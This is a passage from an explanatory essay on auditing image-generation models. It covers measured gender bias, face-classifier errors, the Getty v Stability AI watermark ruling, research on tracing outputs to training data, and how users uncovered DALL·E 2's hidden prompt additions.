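where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the outputs are further from an even split than the data. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of the generated ones, which gives 40 − 25, or 15 points. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that leaned towards women in one set and men in the other. Across the rest, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 points on average.

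This was puzzling, because training pushes a model to imitate its data. The captions largely explained it. In the training data, 59.5% of captions indicated the person's gender, while the prompts never did, and people are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women gave the gender, as in "young female mechanic", compared with 30% of those for men. The prompt "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that don't mention gender, which mostly accompany pictures of men. Women were 40% of the engineers in images whose captions gave a gender and 10% in images whose captions didn't, and they were also 10% of the engineers the model generated.

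Excluding images whose captions mention gender can greatly change the measured gap, as the imaginary beekeepers show. Suppose 25 of 100 training images show women and 75 show men, and their captions mention gender as often as those of the mechanics. The exclusion leaves 8 women and 52.5 men on average, so women are 13% of the remainder. The gap between the training data and the model's 10% shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3, although neither the model nor its data has changed.

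Captions and prompts also differed in subject. Training captions with the word "president" covered the heads of companies, a cricket board and a basketball team's operations, whereas the model produced images of heads of state from the bare prompt. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a text-similarity program to find the 500 captions closest to each prompt. Finally, they gave the model the training captions as prompts.

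| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender terms | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender terms | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look a little better than it should, because some captions state the person's gender. When a caption says "female", the model only has to follow the caption, which it did about 98% of the time. For captions without gender terms, the figure was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained unexplained in the closest comparison with ordinary prompts. It was 1.11 points when the prompt asked for a photo of the face and 8.72 when it asked for a portrait photo.

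A user who asks for an engineer is still just as likely to get a man, but the explanation changes, because most of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing a vague prompt with detailed captions. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of how generation settings affect bias, avoids giving a LAION baseline for "lawyer" for the same reason.

Small changes in a request can even reverse the result. Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" but mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". Newer commercial systems are also sensitive to wording. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, sent OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four phrases that people treat as interchangeable, 400 times each. Women were 0.8% of the results for "a human being" and 72.5% for "someone". In a much smaller test, *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports that a prompt written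 to encourage diversity raised the share of women among software engineers drawn by Google's Imagen 4 from zero to 90%.

The share of women in a system's portraits of attorneys therefore depends on the wording of the prompt. A critic who tries only one wording may be describing the effect of that wording more than how the system portrays attorneys in general.

### Labelling people who do not exist

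Unlike a worker answering a labour survey, an invented attorney has no gender or ethnicity to report, so an audit can measure only how the picture looks to a person or a program. That is why Luccioni and colleagues used clusters. A cluster share isn't strictly a share of women, because some of the clusters they counted also contain many portraits made with the term "non-binary". They also had a separate program write captions and counted the words "woman" and "man". Women made up 38%, 33% and 20% of the gendered captions for the three systems, close to the 39%, 34% and 18% found by averaging the five rows of the cluster table. Agreement between such different methods is good evidence that the deficit of women was real.

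Ethnicity is harder to judge from a face. The program that Bianchi and colleagues used had to label every face White, Black or Asian, depending on which group's average it most resembled. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested 19 human raters, who identified faces from those three groups correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had two people label the same photographs by race or ethnicity. Their agreement was 0.654, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier agreed with them almost as well (0.638), so a better program would not remove this uncertainty.

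Errors in gender labels can change an audit's conclusion. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a free program for analysing faces, and their most surprising result was that 57.6% of their images for ten mostly female occupations, including nurse and librarian, showed men. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested DeepFace on faces that they had asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw as women or men. It correctly labelled 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women. Another program, FairFace, correctly labelled 98.9% of the men and 96.8% of the women.

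If a program recognises a proportion r of the women and mistakes a proportion e of the men for women, it will report a share of women

f = r·w + e·(1 − w),

where w is the share a perfect labeller would find. Solving for w gives

w = (f − e) ÷ (r − e).

For the ten mostly female occupations, DeepFace classified about 41% of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images as women, compared with 81% women in the workforce. Correcting for the error rates from Doh and colleagues raises the share in the images to about 80%, so they no longer appear to show mostly men. For programmers, the correction raises the share of women only from 2% to about 3%.

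But those error rates can't apply exactly, since they would imply that 116% of the nurses were women. Doh and colleagues had cropped their pictures to the face, which may have made the task harder. Gupta and Brown also checked 50 of their images by eye and disagreed with DeepFace on two, when error rates that high would have produced about eleven disagreements. The true error rate probably lies between the two estimates. That casts doubt on their finding that most people in women's occupations were men, though not on their finding that almost all the programmers were. *BiasIG* (2026) adds to the doubt because it found the sexes fairly balanced in several newer open models, including SDXL, which had produced the largest share of men among the four models Gupta and Brown tested.

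Even good labellers need this kind of correction. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) showed that highly accurate classifiers can still misstate a group's share by several percent, and that correcting for their known mistakes cut one such error from 4.98% to 0.62%. But researchers usually measure those mistakes by testing a classifier on pictures whose prompts named a gender. Occupational prompts don't name one, so a picture of a firefighter in a helmet may have no correct label. Audits that discard unclear pictures, as Seshadri and colleagues did, report each group's share of the clear pictures only.

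### What a skew is evidence of

The outputs of a simple model with open data carry information about its training set. Girrbach and colleagues used programs to label the people in LAION-400M, a smaller dataset related to the one used to train Stable Diffusion. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, they compared the share of women in the images captioned with that word with the share in 100 images generated from it. The correlation was 0.80, and a linear fit accounted for about 64% of the variation between words in the outputs.

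So if such a model draws fewer women as plumbers than as librarians, its training images probably differ in the same direction. The correlation is better evidence for that ranking than for any particular percentage, because it would be just as high if every output share were 20 points too low. Individual occupations can also differ from the overall pattern. *Fair Diffusion* (2023), an earlier comparison, found that Stable Diffusion matched its data for "coach" but not for "firefighter".

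Comparisons that hold other things constant give evidence about the system itself. Balestri gave the prompt "a human being" to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and labelled both sets of images with the same program. Women made up 86.5% of Google's results and 0.8% of OpenAI's. Society can't explain that difference, since both companies draw on the same one. The companies must have differed in their choice of data, their post-training or their product layer, but the outputs don't show which.

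The similarity between the two systems is more likely to have a social cause. The program classified at least 95% of the people each system drew as white. Wei and colleagues also found too many white faces, compared with the world's population, in most of the eight Western and Chinese models they tested. A shared cause seems likely, but it could be only that the developers collected some of the same photographs.

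The test is sharper when the workforce and a social stereotype predict different pictures. In the US figures that Bianchi and colleagues used, cooks are more often white than chefs are, but Stable Diffusion drew most chefs as white and most cooks as not white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues infer that the model had learned to associate whiteness with prestige. One pair of occupations is weak support for a general rule, but it is evidence against the idea that the model mirrors the workforce.

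The best evidence about society in these studies comes from the LAION captions that Seshadri and colleagues examined. When captioning pictures of people repairing cars, writers mentioned gender more than twice as often for women as for men. This difference reflects what the writers expected a mechanic to look like, and researchers can find it in the captions without generating any images.

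## A Getty watermark and a picture drawn from 744 artists: tracing an output to its sources

In December 2022, a user asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a Japanese temple garden "with blooming sakura and kami" (cherry blossom and Shinto spirits). According to the user's post, about half of the pictures had something like the grey Getty Images watermark on them. Getty, a photo agency, puts this watermark on the pictures on its website and supplies unmarked copies to customers who buy a licence. The user concluded that many of the model's training images came from Getty. This inference goes from a few pictures to a particular source, whereas the audits of occupations compared proportions in outputs and training data.

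Mrs Justice Joanna Smith considered the post, among other evidence, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), her High Court judgment in Getty's London lawsuit against Stability AI. The company helped develop Stable Diffusion and released its later versions.

### The watermark in court

Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its pictures without permission to train the model. It dropped this claim shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped a claim that the model's outputs copied its photographs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples. The judge therefore never ruled on whether the training infringed copyright. The legal news site Mondaq reports that she had wording added to a later order to make this clear.

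At trial, Getty offered the watermarks mainly as evidence of trade mark infringement. It had to prove that each version of the model had generated, for at least one user in the UK, an image with a mark resembling "Getty Images" or "iStock", the name of another agency Getty owns. The two sides' technical experts, Professors Farid and Brox, agreed that the model generated the marks because it had trained on pictures with Getty's visible watermark.

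Getty's team prompted the model with captions from Getty's website, reworded captions, and phrases such as "news photo" and "vector art" that seemed likely to bring out a watermark. Getty relied on 95 watermarked images that five early versions of the model produced from these prompts. Professor Brox accepted the experiment as "a proof of existence", and both experts agreed that it could not show how often ordinary users would see a watermark. The High Court also had images that real users had posted online, including the one of the temple gardens. The judge considered each group of versions separately because their training data differed.

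| Versions of Stable Diffusion | Marks that UK users had probably received | Marks infringed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Getty Images and iStock | iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty Images | Getty Images |
| XL and 1.6 | none proved | none |

The findings of infringement rest on three example images. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the judge was careful not to generalise beyond the proven instances. Getty still welcomed the ruling. In a statement that Press Gazette published, it stressed that the court had held the model's provider, not the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the marks.

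Nobody knows how often the marks appeared. Stability ran 1,525 prompts through version 2.1, most from users of Stable Diffusion and the rest from users of Getty's image generator. At most one of the about 6,100 resulting images had a mark, yet the temple garden prompt reportedly produced a mark half the time. By one estimate in evidence, people had made 12.59 billion images with all variants of Stable Diffusion by August 2023, so even an average rate of one in a million would have meant thousands of marks.

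Stability held a much better sample, more than 243 million images that users had generated on its DreamStudio website. Its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be extremely expensive. Getty decided not to ask for them, and the judge held that Getty could not complain afterwards about the lack of evidence.

The later versions produced almost no watermarks. Getty tried 2,600 times to get one from XL and 1.6, using prompts written for the purpose, and failed every time. In separate experiments it got one marked image from XL, of the actor Donald Glover, and three from 1.6, of a stadium in Brisbane. The judge inferred that Stability had filtered the training data more effectively. While developing XL, Stability staff had discussed a marked image and the ongoing "dewatermarking" in an internal chat. One guessed that the mark had survived because people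 copy Getty's pictures to Pinterest, an image-sharing site.

The chat shows two limits on what an outsider can infer from a watermark. The developer may not have taken the pictures from Getty's own website, since marked copies circulate elsewhere. Getty's photographs may also remain in the training data after the marks disappear, because a filter that looks for watermarks wouldn't remove the clean copies that newspapers and advertisers have paid for and published. The judge made no finding on how many of Getty's pictures the developers had used.

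Getty's remaining copyright claim, which didn't depend on the watermarks, was that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy". British law forbids importing or distributing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is such a copy. Getty argued that making the model's parameters would have infringed copyright if the training had taken place in the UK, not that the model contained copies of its photographs. The judge accepted that an article can be intangible, but dismissed the claim because Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's works.

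In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point but refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks (Popple and Acton 2026). Getty's copyright infringement case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal is about what the statute means, so the court could rule for either side without revealing anything more about the training data.

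### Memorised pictures and memorised marks

A diffusion model that has memorised a training picture can estimate the noise in it very accurately, because any difference from the memorised picture must be noise. Memorising a picture that appears once among hundreds of millions hardly reduces the model's total error, but if the picture appears a thousand times, that reduction is counted a thousand times. The experts in the Getty case accordingly presumed that the main cause of memorisation was repetition, combined with patterns that fit badly with the rest of the data.

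The experts took their figures from a 2023 experiment that the High Court calls the Carlini study, after the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, or 175 million in all. If many of the 500 were nearly identical despite starting from different static, the model had probably memorised something, and the researchers compared the result with the training image. They extracted 94 training images almost exactly, about one for every 3,700 captions. According to the experts, such images had between 200 and 3,000 duplicates in the training data. The captions tested were the ones most likely to reproduce training images, so the experiment is weak evidence about the pictures that ordinary prompts produce.

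Repetition also explains the watermarks, but here the mark was repeated across different pictures. The experts reasoned that a model trained on only one stamped photograph, however many times, would have memorised the whole photograph and not just the stamp. To put the stamp on a new temple garden, the model probably had to be trained on many different stamped pictures with many different captions. A garbled mark on an original scene is therefore evidence that the training data included a variety of marked pictures, while a near-exact copy of a photograph is evidence that the data included that photograph, probably repeated. The experts could not say how many marked pictures it takes, and mentioned the range of 200 to 3,000 only as a rough guide, because nobody had measured the figure for watermarks.

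### Removing one artist at a time

Most outputs are not copies and have no watermark. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked whether such a picture depends on any single source. They count an output as attributable to a unit of training data if leaving that unit out of training, with all else equal, would have produced a different output. A unit can be one picture, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist.

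One of their illustrations shows a picture from a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists. Beside it are 744 alternatives, each of which is the picture the model would have generated if one of the artists had been missing from the training data. Dai and Gifford summarise such a set with a number they call the counterfactual radius:

counterfactual radius of y = the largest of d(y, y₁), d(y, y₂), …, d(y, yₙ).

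Here y is the original picture, yᵢ is the picture generated without unit i from the same prompt and the same starting static, and d measures how much two pictures differ. One influential artist among the 744 is enough to make the radius large, so a small radius means that no single removal changes the picture much.

Producing the alternatives would ordinarily mean training 744 more models. Dai and Gifford instead built each model as an ensemble of smaller diffusion models, called components, trained separately on different parts of the data. At every step of generation, a program averages the components' estimates of the noise. The table gives an imaginary example with four components and six artists.

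| Artist | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | trained | trained | – | – |
| B | trained | – | trained | – |
| C | trained | – | – | trained |
| D | – | trained | trained | – |
| E | – | trained | – | trained |
| F | – | – | trained | trained |

To remove artist A, the program switches off components 1 and 2. Components 3 and 4 were never trained on A's work, and at least one of them was trained on the work of each of the other five artists. Every artist has a different combination of components, so this method works for all six. The number of combinations grows very fast with the number of components. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, mostly used 22 components. There are 705,432 ways to choose half of 22, far more than the number of pictures in any of the training sets.

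Switching off components 1 and 2 removes everything the ensemble learned from A, but also half of what it learned from B, C, D and E. This should change the pictures more than losing A alone would, so it can't easily explain a small radius. However, averaging several components might make an ensemble less sensitive to single pictures than an ordinary model, which would favour the result Dai and Gifford report.

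They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images, which they drew from seven public collections of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects, celebrity photographs and art. For each ensemble they computed the radius of 25 to 100 outputs and took the average. The more images an ensemble had trained on, the smaller the average radius tended to be, roughly according to an inverse power law:

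average radius ≈ c × N⁻ᵏ,

where N is the number of training images and c and k are positive constants. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data shrinks the radius by the same proportion. If one tenfold increase cut it by a fifth (an invented figure), two would cut it by 36%. The law fitted well when Dai and Gifford compared images pixel by pixel (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit) and more loosely when a program compared what the images depicted (0.59). They call the trend attribution decay.

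The radius might have fallen only because one picture is a smaller share of 8,192 than of 256. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 units, so that each removal took out the same share of the data whatever the size of the training set. The radius still fell as the training set grew. It also fell in models that take text prompts, and when training sets of different sizes went through the same number of passes.

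To rule out the ensemble design as the cause, they repeated the test with 1,282 ordinary models. They trained one on 256 handwritten digits, another on 1,024, and then one for every way of leaving out a single digit from either set. The average radius was again smaller for the larger set. This answers the worry about averaging, but only for tiny grey images and a fourfold increase in data.

The scope of the result is less certain. A power law approaches zero but never reaches it, so someone has to decide how small a radius makes an output "unattributable". Dai and Gifford found outputs that no removal changed, but only 14 out of 3,731, in an ensemble that drew digits in pure black and white. The finding about artists comes from two of the 24 ensembles. Kaptur, a site about the photography business, points out that commercial models train on about a billion images, several thousand times as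 many as the largest ensemble. The trend suggests that single pictures matter even less at that scale, but nobody has measured this. There are also exceptions to the average. Dai and Gifford note that production models still generate near-exact copies about once in a million images.

### Resemblance without influence

People who suspect that a model has used a certain picture usually compare it side by side with the output. Dai and Gifford tested this practice with two ensembles trained on art. The one trained on 1,336 works generated an image whose closest match, pixel by pixel, was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When they removed everything by Campin, the ensemble produced a clearly different image. The ensemble trained on 50,000 works generated an image closest to *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter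 Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones left that image almost unchanged.

In the case of Jones, the resemblance was real but his paintings had made hardly any difference. To measure how often this happens, Dai and Gifford removed the closest match from the training data, generated the image again, and checked whether the removed picture was still its closest match. They then estimated

false attribution rate = p₁ ÷ p₂,

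where p₁ is the probability that the match stays the same after this removal, and p₂ is the probability that it stays the same after the removal of some other, randomly chosen unit. Dividing by p₂ allows for matches that change for unrelated reasons. If p₁ were 60% and p₂ 80% (invented figures), the rate would be 75%. The measured rate rose with the size of the training set.

This test is strict. It counts an attribution as false even if removing the training picture noticeably changes the output, as long as that picture is still the new output's nearest neighbour. But the earlier study gives a separate reason to doubt resemblance as a guide to an image's sources. For 1,024 outputs of an ensemble trained on only 384 small images, Dai and Gifford listed the eight most similar training images and the eight whose removal changed the output most. The two lists shared at least one image in 272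 cases, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model relies on are spread redundantly through its data. A model can learn how painters handle a distant town or an evening sky from hundreds of landscapes, so an output may look like a Jones without depending on Jones's pictures in particular. A picture's influence can also be hard to see. In the larger ensembles, the images whose removal had the largest effect often looked less like the output than other images did.

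Kaptur goes too far in concluding that creators should stop building cases on resemblance, because the experiments paired each output with its nearest neighbour, however distant. As in the likelihood-ratio test, a resemblance is stronger evidence the less likely it would be without the suspected source. Many painters could have supplied the elements of an Italian view, but the words "Getty Images" in a grey band are very hard to explain without pictures that carried them, and a near-exact copy of a photograph is hard to explain without some copy of that photograph.

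James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious in *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's account of the study. With a reliable attribution method, courts could tell whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect that attribution will fail for the models that matter, so courts will have to assess copying in other ways.

### When several sources each suffice

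In the same account, the researchers move from influence to responsibility, arguing that if removing something changes nothing, it can't be responsible for anything. Dai adds that if this is true of each piece of data, it makes little sense to attribute the output to "any one of them".

The removal test, which checks whether an output changes when one file is taken out of the training set, can miss a clear case of copying. Suppose that a training set contains 500 copies of a photograph, that 200 would be enough for the model to memorise it (both numbers are invented), and that the model reproduces it almost exactly. Removing any one copy leaves 499, so the output stays the same, and by this test none of the 500 files is responsible. Yet the output would not exist if all 500 were removed.

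Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a typical example, two arsonists set fire to opposite ends of a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Each arsonist can truthfully say that the house would have burned down anyway, but few people would let both go free. Dai and Gifford cite the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 analysis of causation starts from what would have happened otherwise. Lewis set symmetrical cases like this one aside because he had no firm opinion about them. A large and repetitive training set produces cases of this kind.

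So the removal test can establish that no single source was necessary, but not that the sources together were unnecessary or that each contributed nothing. Dai's wording stays within this limit, and Dai and Gifford say explicitly that their results concern the removal of one unit at a time. In their 2024 paper, they list as a limitation that they did not consider removing several sources together. They also expect that deleting duplicates from a training set might make outputs easier to attribute, which is consistent with the example of the photograph.

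Other ways of dividing responsibility avoid the paradox. One is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each source its average contribution across every possible order of adding the sources one by one. If either of two pictures is enough to produce a feature, whichever is added first contributes everything and the other nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives one half. With 50,000 interchangeable pictures, each would receive 1/50,000, and the shares would still add up to the whole. However, the number of combinations to test becomes impossibly large as the number of sources grows.

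The Getty watermarks fit this pattern. If the training data contained tens of thousands of stamped photographs, removing one would almost certainly have left the stamp in the outputs, while removing all of them should have eliminated it. Stability did something similar when it filtered the data for its later versions, and the marks all but disappeared, although those versions differed in other ways too. The stamp is therefore strong evidence that Getty's pictures as a group affected the image, but no evidence that any particular photograph did. Attribution decay is compatible with the agreement of the court's experts because it concerns individual pictures, while the experts' agreement concerns the group.

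Outputs can depend on the training data as a whole even when large parts of it are dispensable. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) removed 40% of the training images at random and retrained the model from scratch. Given the same starting noise, the new model generated images strikingly similar to the old ones. Random removal leaves fewer pictures of each kind but keeps every kind. When Dai and Gifford (2024) instead removed every image of one digit or one type of garment, the ensembles generated that class much less often.

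Some press coverage missed this distinction. Gizmodo reported that even if an output looks exactly like an artist's work, removing that work from the training data can leave the output unchanged. Kaptur objects that a model cannot render a specific painting it has no information about. Removing a file leaves the reproductions, crops and descriptions of the same painting that any large collection of web images contains. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai about this, using the example of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. Dai called the scenario speculative, but thought that a model might still generate something like the painting without any Hockneys in its data if traces of it remained, such as parodies. He also said that the model would not exist if every artwork were removed.

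To prove copying, a claimant usually has to establish, among other things, that the developer had access to the picture. A list of the developer's files can show this whatever the outputs look like, although Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". Dai himself finds it "sort of ironic" that, on this reasoning, the more a company infringes in training, the less its outputs infringe.

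Their method could also make outputs less useful as evidence. They suggest that a company could keep generating images until one has a small enough radius, which would guarantee that no single source had affected it much. Gifford regards this as an obligation for the industry. If companies did it routinely, traceable outputs would be missing from any sample outsiders could collect.

### Attribution to groups

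Larger groups of training images may be traceable even when single pictures and artists are too small to trace. *GUDA*, a method presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, estimates how much an output depends on a whole group of training images, such as an artistic style or a type of object. It briefly trains the finished model to behave as if it had never seen the group, then measures how much worse the altered model accounts for the output. A large drop suggests that the group had a strong influence. In tests on styles and object categories, the method identified the most influential group more reliably than visual similarity or methods that score images one by one. It was also much faster than retraining the model without the group.

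Serrà and colleagues instead start from the generated image. They train a copy of the model to forget it, then identify the likely influences by checking which training images the copy has become worse at reconstructing. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish a causal link from a training image to the output, though earlier experiments found that the effects of forgetting an output and of forgetting a training image are correlated. Their method clearly outperformed existing ones on three public datasets, but they consider those datasets far from what large commercial models train on. They also describe earlier attribution methods as too unreliable for practical uses such as dividing royalties among musicians.

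Such progress is compatible with attribution decay. Dai and Gifford explain that researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many influential images at once, which can change an output even when removing any one of them wouldn't. They write that their findings don't rule out tracing outputs to groups of images, but that refining the methods further probably won't make it possible to trace them to individual pictures, people or artists.

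To trace an output to groups, someone has to define the groups beforehand, and the answer depends on where the boundaries fall. If the groups are Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, and either would be enough to produce a certain kind of brushwork, removing one at a time will again suggest that neither matters. A score for "Impressionism" also doesn't show Monet's share, which a painter's estate or the people running a licensing scheme would want to know.

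All these methods need the model, its training images and a record of which images belong to which group. Outsiders could in principle apply them to early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose developers published the parameters and trained on the open LAION collection, but not to a commercial model whose developer keeps the parameters and training data secret. Kaptur infers that any usable record of sources has to exist before training begins, as lists of files, signed licences and credentials attached to the pictures.

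## "A sign that spells": detecting a developer's hidden changes to prompts

In July 2022, users of DALL·E 2 worked out from a few odd pictures that OpenAI was adding words to their requests without telling them. They couldn't inspect the model, its training data or the altered requests. OpenAI later confirmed that they were right.

### The announcement and the signs

OpenAI had been previewing DALL·E 2 since April, and early users had complained of the kind of skew that later audits of occupations measured. On July 18, OpenAI announced a new technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique worked "at the system level" on prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely than before to say that the pictures included people of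 diverse backgrounds. The post gave no baseline, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also didn't explain how the technique worked.

Anyone who compared pictures from before and after that date would have seen a real improvement. Offert and Phan (2024) write in *A sign that spells* that such a user could only assume that OpenAI had improved how it sampled pictures from the model or had removed some of the model's bias. The second explanation had a precedent, since OpenAI had already corrected the shortage of women that its data filter had caused.

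The same day, Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". It returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. Zhang's prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A request for pixel art of a person with a text sign produced a woman and the word "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with "BLACK MALE" written below him.

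Baio concluded that OpenAI's technique was to add words for race or gender to the end of some prompts. If so, the model had received something like "a person holding a sign that says black" and had drawn the added word on the sign.

### Why a sign was better evidence than a portrait

A portrait of a Black firefighter could not have shown whether OpenAI had retrained the model to draw more Black firefighters or added "black" to the prompt, because the picture would look much the same either way. A thousand portraits would measure the share of Black firefighters more precisely, but they wouldn't distinguish the two explanations if both predicted the same share.

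An added word such as "black" describes the person when it follows "firefighter", but when it follows the unfinished prompt "a sign that says", it becomes the text on the sign. A retrained model that received no extra word would have to fill the sign with something else, which in 2022 was usually gibberish. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt.

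The difference is easy to see with invented probabilities.

| Result | If OpenAI had changed the data or the model | If OpenAI was adding words | Likelihood ratio for added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait of a Black firefighter | 15 in 100 | 15 in 100 | 1 |
| Sign that reads "black" or "female" | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |

The shared pictures could still have misled people, because users share surprising signs and delete dull ones. The Daily Beast reported that words for race or gender appeared only occasionally. But anyone who suspected the shared pictures were flukes could try the prompt again. With the probabilities in the table, 50 new pictures would include at least one sign with such a word 99.5% of the time if OpenAI was adding words, and 0.5% of the time if it wasn't.

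The word "black" could also have come from the training data, which probably included photographs of protesters with placards about Black lives. That explanation works less well for "BLACK MALE", which is more like an entry on a form than a slogan. It also doesn't explain why several words for race and gender appeared in the week when OpenAI announced a change concerning race and gender.

The signs left a good deal open. They could not show how often OpenAI added words, because the share of signs with such a word is

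P(word on sign) = P(OpenAI adds it) × P(the model draws it legibly, given that it is in the prompt).

If 10% of signs had a legible added word, OpenAI might have been altering 20% of prompts, with half the words legible, or 50% of prompts, with a fifth of them legible. A user could have estimated how often the words were legible by typing them in full and counting the legible signs. OpenAI might also have changed the model, which the signs couldn't show, so Baio's conclusion that the technique only added words went a little beyond the evidence.

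An OpenAI spokesperson told New Scientist that the company altered prompts that were "underspecified" and chose the race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests, so we have only the company's word for the weights. Its statements may not describe the system exactly. In its announcement, OpenAI limited the technique to prompts that described a person, but Baio's prompt, as Offert and Phan quote it, mentions only a sign.

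### DALL·E 3 and visible rewriting

Offert and Phan could still get such signs from DALL·E 2 in October 2023, including one for a lawyer whose garbled letters they read as "East Asia". By then OpenAI had begun to rewrite prompts openly. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT turned a user's request into a more detailed prompt for the new image model. The rewritten prompts left out the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and specified people's attributes when the user hadn't.

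The ChatGPT interface showed users the rewritten prompt. In December 2023, Offert and Phan asked for a lawyer holding a sign that spells ' ', with only a space between the quotation marks. ChatGPT's version specified a "young East Asian male lawyer" and "a blank white sign". The added words no longer appeared on the sign, so Baio's probe had stopped working, but users didn't need it because they could read the rewritten prompt. If OpenAI had hidden that prompt, users might have taken the same blank sign as evidence that the system added nothing.

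The system card also reports that in an early trial, the people in the model's pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by adjusting ChatGPT's instructions so that the rewritten prompts described more varied people. An audit of the finished product would therefore have measured the model and those instructions together.

OpenAI considered stronger measures and tested internally how well the rewritten prompts met its aims. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the simpler version, citing performance, speed and user experience. Its wish to keep users from waiting was therefore part of the reason for the skew that remained in DALL·E 3's pictures, which a critic might have blamed on prejudice in the training data.

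Some rewriting produced results that would have been very puzzling without the prompt. When one request described tiny potato kings in a palace built of golden potatoes, the rewritten version added a "middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and a young white woman with freckles to the potato citizens. Added words could also affect parts of a picture that they didn't describe. When OpenAI inserted "Japanese" into a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred park behind him changed too. In a picture of two musicians, describing the guitarist as "Asian" made the violinist look Asian too, although describing him as "African" had no such effect. A viewer looking for the effects of such a policy would naturally check the faces of the people it was meant for, and would miss these other changes.

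### What criticism of datasets leaves out

Offert and Phan think the episode shows the limits of "dataset critique", which explains a system's failures by examining its training data. They value such work, including Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's exposure of racist and sexist categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard in computer vision. But as Offert and Phan put it, "OpenAI did not fix the model but the user", so someone who studied only DALL·E 2's data could not have explained why its pictures changed on July 18.

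Offert and Phan also object to treating the model as a passive copy of its data, citing computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that a model's design contributes to its faults. Another difficulty is that nobody can browse LAION's billions of pictures, so critics search it with a tool that runs on CLIP, an image-and-text model. What they see of the dataset therefore already depends on how CLIP measures similarity. Finally, Offert and Phan think that critics who list the kinds of picture missing from a dataset encourage the belief that a large enough collection would represent the world completely.

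Offert and Phan propose studying how models organise concepts. CLIP, for example, represents every picture as a list of 512 numbers, which get their meaning from how near the picture is to others. No single number in the list stands for race, yet systems such as DALL·E 2 generate white people by default. Offert and Phan call this default so durable that only blunt measures, such as adding hidden words to the end of prompts, can interrupt it.

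The episode strongly supports examining the product as well as the data. It gives weaker support to the claim about durability, because a company may add words to prompts simply to avoid the cost and delay of retraining. OpenAI did change the data for its next model, DALL·E 3. According to the OpenAI card, it relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent images, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women and biased the model against generating images of women. Datasets can also explain things that the model and product can't. Seshadri and colleagues needed LAION's captions to find out why Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the scarcity of women among engineers.

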